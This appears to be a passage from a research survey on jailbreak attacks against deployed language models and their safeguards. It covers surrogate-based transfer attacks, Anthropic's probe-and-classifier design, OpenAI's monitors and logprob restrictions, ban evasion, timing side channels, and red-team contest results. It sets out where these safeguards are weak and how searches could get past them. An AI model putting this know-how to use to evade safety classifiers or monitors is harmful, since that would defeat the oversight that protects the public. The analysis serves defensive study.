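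*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a much weaker result. The study optimized an image on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts pictures, and used it to attack GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-5, the success rate was 24% without any attack and 26% with the image. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 30% to 20%. Without the no-attack rates for comparison, the 26% and 20% might have looked like successful transfer.

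The researchers blame the difference in size, since the targets were probably at least ten times as large as the surrogate, but they could not afford to test a surrogate of similar size. Image attacks and conversation attacks differ in many other ways, so the contrast with the 70% on GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate.

*JailBound* (2026), published in November, reports how well attacks built on Qwen2.5-14B transferred to many other models. The attacks succeeded least often on systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, more often on Gemini models, and most often on several open models, including Vicuna and Qwen3.5-9B. Success rates among the Llama models again did not follow size, averaging 50.2% on the 1-billion-parameter version, 26.1% on the 3-billion version and 41.2% on the 8-billion version.

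*JailBound* also compared two groups of prompts from the same search. The prompts that scored highest on the surrogate transferred less well than those chosen for how sensitive the surrogate's safety behaviour was to them. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the rate was 48.4% for the highest-scoring prompts and 64.6% for the second group. This is consistent with the GCG and RAILS experiments, where optimising further on the surrogate eventually made the attack less effective on other models.

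OpenAI's models were among the most resistant in this study, but GPT-5 was about as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Flash to the invented conversations. One possible reason is that those conversations came from a search on OpenAI's own open-weight model, which may share more with GPT-5 than a Qwen model does, but that would not explain the 70% on Gemini 3 Flash. The attacks also differed, so a provider's low rate in one experiment does not show that its models resist transferred attacks in general.

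### Evidence from an interview

Some practitioners describe transfer as more reliable than these mixed results suggest. The September 2026 notes to CyberScoop's podcast interview with Matt Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mention jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson helped introduce GCG and now heads Gray Swan AI, a company that runs large public contests in breaking AI systems.

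Fredrikson is well placed to know, and the statement conflicts with the image study, in which attacks transferred weakly from small surrogates. But the CyberScoop notes don't include models, dates or success rates. The statement may refer to the 2023 experiments, in which suffixes built on Vicuna worked on GPT-4, then a frontier system. The notes therefore don't show that a suffix from a small open model would work on a frontier system of late 2026.

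### Transfer to a private safety classifier

The experiments above measured whether a closed model gave a harmful answer, not whether a prompt built on a surrogate could get past a particular private safety classifier. Hayase and colleagues achieved high evasion rates on OpenAI's moderation service, but their attack used scores from the service itself, so those rates don't show whether a prompt built on a surrogate would work.

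A suitable surrogate is also harder to find for a private classifier than for a closed chat model. Many open chat models have learned to refuse roughly the same requests as closed ones, and some have trained on closed models' answers, but a company's private classifier may have no similar public model. According to *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), surrogates trained to imitate the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 predicted the guardrails' verdicts well even on a different kind of attack. This agreement doesn't show that an attack built on a surrogate would bypass the real guardrail.

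In the three-word example, target B classified the original text the same way as the surrogate but still blocked the changed one. Two real classifiers could likewise give the same result on most texts but misclassify different ones.

### A production malware detector

The most detailed test on a deployed classifier comes from email security. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a component of Gmail. Magika identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to a suitable malware scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika gets the type wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner not designed to catch it.

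Google had released Magika as open source, with exactly the same parameters as the version in Gmail. The public version was therefore an ideal surrogate for the attackers, since it gave any outsider white-box access to a working part of Gmail's defenses.

The team, most of whom worked at Google, adapted GCG to change bytes in a file instead of tokens in a prompt. They changed only bytes that could be altered without breaking the file or changing its format. Changing 13 bytes fooled the public model in 90% of cases across seven common file types.

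With Google's permission, they then sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, and it arrived. This shows that the attack could work on the real system, but the test used only a single file. That file also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, which Magika does not control.

The rest of the study measured how much the attack loses when the surrogate is no longer an exact copy:

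| What the attacker holds | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own parameters | 5 | 90% |
| One copy retrained from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| 512 copies trained without the target's secret key | 50 | 20% |

The attack in the first row needs fewer than 13 bytes because the altered file does not have to work. The second row shows the effect of retraining the private model with the same design and similar training data. The success rate falls to 35%, even though the attacker may change twice as many bytes.

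Retraining alone was not a lasting defense. When the attackers trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target's own parameters. With up to 4,096 surrogates, they also raised the success rate above 90% on a private model that read different parts of each file.

Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples of the attack. This training helped against small changes, but accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and below 90% when it covered 15. Gmail handles so many files that even a small loss of accuracy would affect many users.

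The defense that Google finally deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before Magika processes them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. An attacker can train copies of the model with other keys, but the target's key scrambles a change that fools those copies into a different one. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

With this defense, an attacker with 512 surrogates needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not come from transfer, because changing that many bytes at random also causes some errors. The defense does not stop an attacker who obtains the key or who searches by querying the deployed system directly. The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a malware author can often change far more than 50.

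For safety classifiers, the study supports McKenzie and colleagues' advice not to publish a deployed safeguard or a model closely related to it. It also shows that a private copy with slightly different weights offers only limited protection if outsiders can train good surrogates.

Nasr and colleagues think the fix works for Magika because file types differ in strong patterns that survive the scrambling, but they don't know whether it would work on tasks with subtler patterns. A classifier that has to judge a request by its meaning could lose much of its accuracy if its input were scrambled.

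## What deployed safeguards reveal and why the search loses its signal

An automatic jailbreak search is easiest when the attacker has the target's weights or scores, the target stays the same between queries, and the number of queries is unlimited. Documents from Anthropic and OpenAI show how far these conditions hold for their systems. Because the companies wrote the documents themselves, and OpenAI says it withholds details that would help attackers, the documents are better evidence of how the safeguards are built than of how well they work.

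### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The most detailed public account of a deployed safeguard is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 as a successor to its 2025 paper on separate input and output classifiers. Testers had found two ways around the older design. They could split up a harmful request, hide the pieces in harmless-looking text, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier given only the answer did not flag it.

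Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It used 50% more computing than the older pair, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system works as follows:

1. While the model writes, a linear probe computes a harm score from its activations.
2. If that score is above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text.
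3. The system combines the two scores and compares the result with a threshold.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is a logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a score between 0 and 1 (h in the three-word example).

Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally classifies live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

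An outsider can see little of this. Suppose, for example, that the probe escalates any exchange with a logit above 0, and the system blocks any exchange with a combined logit above 2.

| Exchange | Probe | Second classifier | Combined | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | not run | none | an answer |
| B | 1.0 | −3.0 | −0.80 | an answer |
| C | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.80 | a block |
| D | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.65 | a block |

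A user can't tell from the result that B came under suspicion and A did not, or that C and D failed for different reasons. If an attacker rewords C and lowers the second classifier's logit from 5.0 to 3.5, the combined logit falls to about 2.1. That is most of the way to the threshold, but the attacker still sees a block.

The first stage is also a possible weak point. An exchange that stays below the probe's threshold never reaches the second classifier, so an attacker only needs to evade the probe.

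### How the probe works

The probe is a very simple classifier with unusually rich input. At token t it computes

z(t) = W · a(t) + b

Here a(t) lists the model's activations at that token from all of its layers, and the probe learns the numbers W and b in training. In the paper's example, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe has about 188,000 weights. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

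A single odd token could push z(t) up by chance, so the probe averages its logits over neighbouring tokens. Training uses a window of 16 tokens, and the deployed version uses a running average that gives more weight to recent ones.

Training also has to deal with answers that start harmlessly and become harmful later. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so an ordinary loss would punish the probe for calling the harmless opening harmless. Anthropic weights the loss at each token by

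w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

where z̄ is the averaged logit, τ is a constant (1 in the experiments) and the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. If an exchange had just two positions, with averaged logits of −3 and 3, the first would get about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can then give a low score to the opening and a high one once the harm appears.

This makes the probe awkward to attack even with full access. GCG's usual loss covers one fixed opening sentence, which the attacker can choose in advance. To get past the probe, the attacker has to keep the averaged logit low throughout an answer that the model hasn't written yet and that changes with the prompt.

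Cost seems to have been the main reason for adding the probe. The paper compares four designs, with the cost of the older pair of classifiers set at 100%:

| Design | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

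The last design needs little extra compute because it reuses activations the model has already produced. It also makes the safeguard harder to copy, since those activations never leave Anthropic's servers.

### What an outsider would have to copy

A transfer attack on this system would need a surrogate for each stage. The probe's surrogate would need a model whose activations resemble those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with similar values of W and b. The second stage's surrogate would need to be a text classifier that makes much the same mistakes as the fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Both underlying models are closed. The paper gives the mixing weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but an attacker can't use them without computing the two logits.

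The second classifier is probably easier to imitate, because an outsider could train an open model on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, which is roughly how Anthropic trains its own. But a surrogate built only from text classifiers would probably miss part of what the probe detects. Anthropic's researchers found that on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 agreed less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones.

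The outsider could also train a probe on an open model. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways, so the result would depend on how closely the open model resembles Claude, which the outsider cannot measure directly.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible if the attacker works only with text, but less clear if the attacker has the weights of both the model and the probe. Such an attacker could compute the gradient of the probe's score and add the score to the loss. The paper's robustness figures come from people trying to break the system and from saved jailbreaks, so they don't cover attackers who have the weights. The probe's advantage over outsiders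 may therefore depend mostly on Claude's weights staying private.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar two-stage safeguard against help with biological weapons. First, a fast classifier decides only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a second model reasons about which part of a written list of biological threats the text falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, calls to external tools and the model's final answer.

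Anthropic's first-stage probe detects harmful exchanges, while OpenAI's first-stage classifier detects whether the subject is biology. An attacker who makes a dangerous biology question sound like homework might lower the probe's score, but the question would still go to OpenAI's reasoning monitor because of its subject. To avoid the monitor, the attacker would have to hide the subject itself, which may leave the model unable to give a useful answer.

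OpenAI reports how often each tier was right:

| Tier | Share of target content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the content it should have caught, but the test deliberately included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the miss rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. The test also used a fixed set of examples, whereas an attacker can keep trying new ones.

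The reasoning monitor resembles GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the published classifier that Claudini's algorithms attacked using its gradients. An outsider has no access to the private monitor's gradients and doesn't see its reasoning or the category it assigned.

OpenAI has since added a layer that resembles Anthropic's probe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models in that family, Sol and Terra, have activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. An outsider would again need the activations of a closed model to copy these classifiers.

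### How OpenAI's API came to return less

Neither company's safeguard gives users its internal scores. But OpenAI's API once returned log-probabilities that helped attackers get past a model's own refusals, and the company has narrowed that access in steps.

Hayase and colleagues recount that until about September 2023, customers could get the log-probability of every token in a prompt from OpenAI's API. An attacker could therefore send a jailbreak followed by the wanted answer and calculate the loss from a single request. After OpenAI removed that feature, the API still returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens and let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token.

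Together, those two features revealed the probability of tokens outside the top five. If a token has probability p and the customer adds a bias b to its logit, its new probability is

p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

A bias of 10 raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.69, which puts it in the top five. The customer knows the biased probability p′ and the bias b, and can solve for the original probability p. Repeating this for each token of the wanted answer in turn takes at least one request per token.

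In March 2024, OpenAI changed the API so that the bias no longer affected the reported log-probabilities. The bias still affected which token the model chose, so the customer could use a slower method and search for the smallest bias that makes a token the model's first choice. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest one. The customer learns from each request only whether the bias was large enough. If the gap is between 0 and 32, finding it to within 0.125 takes eight requests, since each one halves the range.

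For an invented target of 20 tokens, the cost of computing the loss of a single prompt would have risen as follows:

| Period | Method | Requests per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Until about September 2023 | Read the log-probabilities of the prompt | 1 |
| Until March 2024 | Add a bias and solve for the probability | 20 |
| After March 2024 | Search for the bias that changes the choice | 160 |

An attack that compares thousands of prompts could still work at 160 requests each, but the bill would be much larger.

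OpenAI's current API returns log-probabilities for only some models. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, still lists log-probabilities and logit bias, but the log-probabilities cover only tokens the model has written. The page also warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they return none. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and log-probabilities appear to remain available in that mode.

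The restriction is older than GPT-6. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates it to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the API's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

OpenAI presents this restriction as a compatibility matter, alongside other settings that its reasoning models don't accept, so security may not be the reason for it. Either way, an attacker can no longer run the 2024 attacks in their original form on OpenAI's strongest reasoning models.

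Even full log-probabilities would help with only one of the two barriers. They give the answering model's probability for each token, which can guide a search for a prompt that the model won't refuse, but they don't show how close the text is to a safety classifier's threshold.

### A target that changes during the search

A search builds on small improvements, so each one has to keep working while the attacker looks for the next. In the laboratory they do, because researchers test against a fixed copy of the model. But a deployed system can change for everyone when the company updates it, or for a single user when that user looks suspicious.

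The second kind of change is more damaging to a search. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. Its monitoring also takes in more context for high-risk users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained this adjustable refusal boundary into the model itself.

An attacker's own queries could therefore move the boundary they are meant to locate. Suppose a search lowers a prompt's logit from 5 to 3 when the threshold is 2, and the company then marks the account as high-risk and lowers the threshold to 0. The prompt is still 3 above the threshold, as it was at the start. Real systems may not adjust a single threshold, but a stricter rule for suspected attackers would have much the same effect.

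Company-wide updates are slower but can undo a finished attack. OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, adds a mitigation and tests again. It had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously during deployment.

New models can also make old prompts less useful. On one set of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, refused 91.5%. Some of that gain may come from training Astra against attacks similar to those in the test, so new attacks might do better. An attacker with a stock of old prompts would still have to start again on many of them.

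### The query arithmetic

Invented numbers give a sense of how much a missing score can cost. Suppose a classifier gives a text a score of 0.995 and blocks anything above 0.5. A score of 0.995 is a logit of

ln(0.995 / 0.005) ≈ 5.3

and the threshold of 0.5 is a logit of 0. The attacker tries random changes to the text and keeps those that lower the score. Suppose that one change in 100 helps and that each helpful change lowers the logit by 0.13. The attacker then needs 5.3/0.13, or about 41 helpful changes, and about 41 × 100 = 4,100 queries.

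| Helpful changes so far | Logit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 | 0.995 | blocked |
| 1 | 5.17 | 0.994 | blocked |
| 20 | 2.70 | 0.937 | blocked |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.525 | blocked |
| 41 | −0.03 | 0.493 | not blocked |

This works only if the score is fairly precise, because the first helpful change lowers it by only 0.0007. If the system rounded its scores to one decimal place, the attacker would see 1.0 until the nineteenth helpful change and could not recognise the first eighteen.

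An attacker who sees only decisions gets the same answer, "blocked", for the first 40 helpful changes, and so can't tell which ones to keep. The alternative is to make many changes at once and hope that the result passes. Suppose each such attempt has a one-in-a-million chance. The expected number of attempts is then

1 / 0.000001 = 1,000,000

and the system would flag all but the last. The chance of success within n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. After 4,100 attempts, the number that was enough with scores, it is about 0.4%. It reaches 50% after about 693,000 attempts and 95% after about 3 million.

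The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and it largely determines the result. If the attacker had to find 41 particular changes at once, each with a one in 100 chance, the odds would be 1 in 10⁸², so one in a million already allows for a great many ways to pass. But if one attempt in 1,000 passed, blind search would take about 1,000 queries and the score-guided search would be slower. Blind search is slower only when the chance per attempt is below one in 4,100.

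The score-guided estimate also assumes that helpful changes never run out, that their effects add up, and that the score has no noise, but real searches get stuck. Both estimates count texts that pass the classifier, including some that the model behind it would refuse or answer uselessly.

A person can also think about why a request failed and choose better attempts than random changes would produce, and model replies often contain hints that a bare "blocked" does not. An attacker can instead start from a harmless request that passes and make it gradually more harmful until the system blocks it. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues did something similar with images. The million queries therefore apply to a laboratory search that has lost its score, and not every attacker would need that many.

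### Account bans and pattern detection

A search on a live service also uses up accounts. Suppose a company closes an account after 50 flagged requests, and the attacker sends one query every ten seconds.

| | With scores | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected queries | 4,100 | 1,000,000 |
| Time | 11 hours | 116 days |
| Accounts needed | 82 | 20,000 |

The score-guided search also gets flagged repeatedly, because the text stays above the threshold until the end. A leaked score shortens the search, but a system that counts flagged requests can still detect it. An attack built entirely on a surrogate avoids this problem, since the operator sees only the finished prompt.

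According to OpenAI's guide for API developers, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

An attacker could spread the invented search's 4,100 queries over the seven-day warning period at about 24 an hour, whereas a million queries would require more than 1.6 every second. The warning period alone would do little to stop someone who had scores, but OpenAI can also act sooner by limiting access or blocking the account.

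Many applications send requests to OpenAI on behalf of their own customers, so OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. In clear cases, OpenAI blocks that identifier from its models, and it says it currently has no way to reverse the block. Identifiers are optional, and OpenAI asks developers who use them to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The guide mentions only suspicious activity in biology and chemistry as current grounds for blocking, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats someone who searches for jailbreaks on other subjects.

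A banned attacker could switch to other accounts. OpenAI says it takes measures against people who return under new accounts, and that it may require API customers to provide payment or identity information. It may also report extreme cases to the police. A determined attacker might be able to buy or steal 82 accounts, but 20,000 would be much harder to obtain and to operate unnoticed.

Automatic searches also produce a recognisable pattern of queries. Each query differs from the previous one by a word or a token, and nearly all of them contain the same harmful request. OpenAI says its automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. It gives no detection rates, but thousands of near-copies of a blocked request should be among the easier patterns to find. A person who tries a few dozen different ideas over several weeks would be harder to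 detect.

Tests on GPT-5 suggest how quickly flags accumulate. Participants in a contest run by Gray Swan were blocked every four messages on average. At that rate, 4,100 messages would bring about 1,000 blocks. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer, but OpenAI says that creating it would have got an ordinary account banned. This is OpenAI's judgement rather than an observed result, because the institute was testing with permission. The institute also had information that outsiders lack, including the monitor's design and its written reasoning.

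Bans work best against attackers who need the service to search for a jailbreak. They do little against someone who gets a working prompt from another person, at least until that prompt is flagged too.

### Moderation services that return scores

The main exception is a service that returns its scores on purpose, such as OpenAI's free omni-moderation tool. OpenAI now also offers these scores with a generated answer, one set for the request and another for the response, so a developer needs only one call. The API reference lists two modes for this feature, "score" and "block".

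OpenAI advises against blocking automatically on these scores, but some software makes that easy. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for its safeguard toolkit, includes a sample rule that refuses a request if OpenAI's tool flags it, and then checks whether the violence score is above 0.5. If an application used such a rule as its only filter, an attacker could run the whole search on the moderation tool, sending the application only text that had passed. The attacker would then have the signal the search needs and as many attempts as the moderation tool allows.

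OpenAI plans to upgrade the model behind the tool continuously and warns developers that they may need to adjust rules based on particular scores. An upgrade could also stop an attacker's text from working, though the attacker could then query the new version in the same way.

Text that passes omni-moderation might not pass the safeguards on OpenAI's own models. The tool's categories include hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit acts, but none is specifically for biology or cybersecurity, the subjects of the company's strictest real-time checks. Those checks also use different classifiers. The exception applies mainly to applications that other developers build on the moderation tool.

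### Published safety models

If an organisation runs a published safety model unchanged, outsiders can also search for attacks in private, as the white-box attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Magika showed. This is less certain to work when the published model only resembles the deployed one. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes the second tier of GPT-5.6's monitor as similar to OpenAI's published safety models. If so, those models might serve as surrogates for it, but similar training doesn't make the weights the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which the published models wouldn't replicate.

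### Unintended leaks

A system can also reveal more than its designers intended. For example, Labunets and colleagues used the training loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service to guide prompt injections. In a chat service, the most likely leaks come from timing and partial answers.

Real-time checks on GPT-5.6 can pause an answer for several seconds while classifiers review it. A user who sees the answer resume after a pause may have learned that the text came close to a block. In the invented example of Anthropic's two stages, a similar pause would let an outsider tell exchange B from exchange A, which otherwise look the same. There would then be three possible results instead of two: answered at once, answered after a check, and blocked. This is much less informative than a score, and network delays would add noise, but a search could use it to prefer some blocked or unblocked texts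 over others.

The point at which a system stops an answer could reveal still more. If one version of a prompt produces 20 words before the block and another produces 200, the second seems closer to success. An attacker could use the word count as a rough score, although a long harmless introduction would also raise it.

OpenAI can withhold the whole answer from suspected users until its checks are complete, which would remove this signal. If the answer fails, the user receives none of it. The user may still notice a delay, but every failed attempt looks much the same.

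Someone who intercepts encrypted traffic can learn about the content of a streamed answer from the size of each piece, so OpenAI adds random characters to make the sizes more uniform. Developers can turn this padding off to save bandwidth. The padding protects users' conversations from eavesdroppers but doesn't hide a classifier's verdict from the person who sent the prompt.

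## Red-team tests, surveys and case reports

Red teams testing deployed systems usually have the same access as a customer. They send a prompt and receive an answer or a block, so their results show what attackers can achieve without gradients or classifier scores. There is less evidence about criminals and other real attackers, and much of it comes from older research on spam and phishing.

### Anthropic's bounty tests

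Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks in systems guarded by its classifiers. Participants attacked the models through an API and had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top payment ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round.

Language models graded the answers. For each question, they drew up a list of key details from the answers of a model without safeguards. A red-teamer's answer passed if it scored at least half as well on that list as the unprotected model. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on six or more of the eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the results for four systems:

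| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Methods that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system (probe, then a classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

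Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours. On the oldest system, four methods succeeded on all eight questions, and their finders estimated that these took 27 hours on average to find.

Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system, meaning that no method succeeded on all eight questions. The one vulnerability found succeeded on six or seven. That would make it universal under the definition the same paper quotes from Anthropic's earlier work, which requires success on only a majority of questions.

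One vulnerability is also too few to measure the improvement precisely. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the system in the third row, they would have produced one or none about half the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

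Anthropic ran and graded the tests itself, and its bounty rules shaped what participants tried. For the last two systems, it raised the top payment, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants practice questions with the grading lists. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective. But Anthropic also cut the reward for methods that worked on fewer questions, so participants had less reason to develop them. A bounty hunter will also probably stop when the likely payment is no longer worth the time, while someone who wants a weapon may keep trying.

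Although the third row shows zero, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic doesn't describe the tools, so it's unclear whether they included a guided search.

Attempts on the production system averaged one every 32 seconds, which suggests that some participants in the programme used scripts too. A script doesn't need scores, since it can send many versions of a prompt and record which ones get through.

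The two kinds of attack that Anthropic describes in detail, splitting up a request and disguising the answer, need no gradients either. An attacker can devise both by thinking about what text each classifier receives. These attacks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks.

Anthropic also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks. An attacker who finds such a bug doesn't have to fool the classifiers.

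### Recombining public techniques

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on models from four companies in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, changes of encoding and scripted follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. The team adapted them instead of copying them because companies patch widely circulated prompts.

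The blocks fit together in more than 100 million valid ways. The team tested 1,500 of these combinations. It drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team tested in stages. A combination first had to work on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 others. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks. The one vulnerability in Anthropic's production system worked on six of Anthropic's eight questions, which is also 75%, so it might have counted under this rule.

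| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

All of these attacks went through the companies' APIs and used no internal information. The follow-up messages were fixed in advance, so the attacks did not adapt to the model's replies.

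Against the two weaker models, the expert's experience seems to have provided much of the guidance that gradients or scores provide in a laboratory search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's combinations were not tailored to any particular model and mostly used a few techniques with a good track record.

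The lack of successes on Claude Fable 5 doesn't rule out a large number of working jailbreaks. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. At that rate, 300,000 of 100 million combinations would work. The expert's 500 failures make a number that high less likely, because the expert's choices worked far more often than random ones on the other two models.

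Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for prompts that work against the target, including GCG, because running them for so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, on which fixed prompts tend to fail. The leaderboard therefore shows that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break without a search, but it doesn't show how well Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would resist one.

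The counts of successes are probably too low. Three automated judges checked whether each response complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the expected harmful details. The team compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. Neither they nor the human labellers checked whether the harmful details were correct.

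According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price, and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would first have to build something similar, but FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

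### Contests and government tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests that Gray Swan has run since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages led to a "break", Gray Swan's term for a successful attack, and roughly a quarter of the participants achieved at least one. Break rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

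Gray Swan also tests new models on private sets of attacks that draw on its contests. For requests about chemical and biological weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% and 2.9% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

Gray Swan's contests count breaks on single requests, so their results can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. They also provide little evidence about transfer attacks, because Gray Swan hides the models' identities during a contest, and a participant who doesn't know the target can't choose a surrogate that resembles it.

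According to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. The time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Requests about biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Institute testers sometimes know more about a safeguard than an outsider would, as they did with GPT-5, so a typical attacker may need longer.

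In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack using only classifier decisions had beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000. The attack on OpenAI's classifier used accounts exempt from bans.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Paid testers work under rules and may use different methods than criminals do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academic and industry researchers, makes the best-known argument about real attackers. It argues that they use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritized defenses against more sophisticated attacks.

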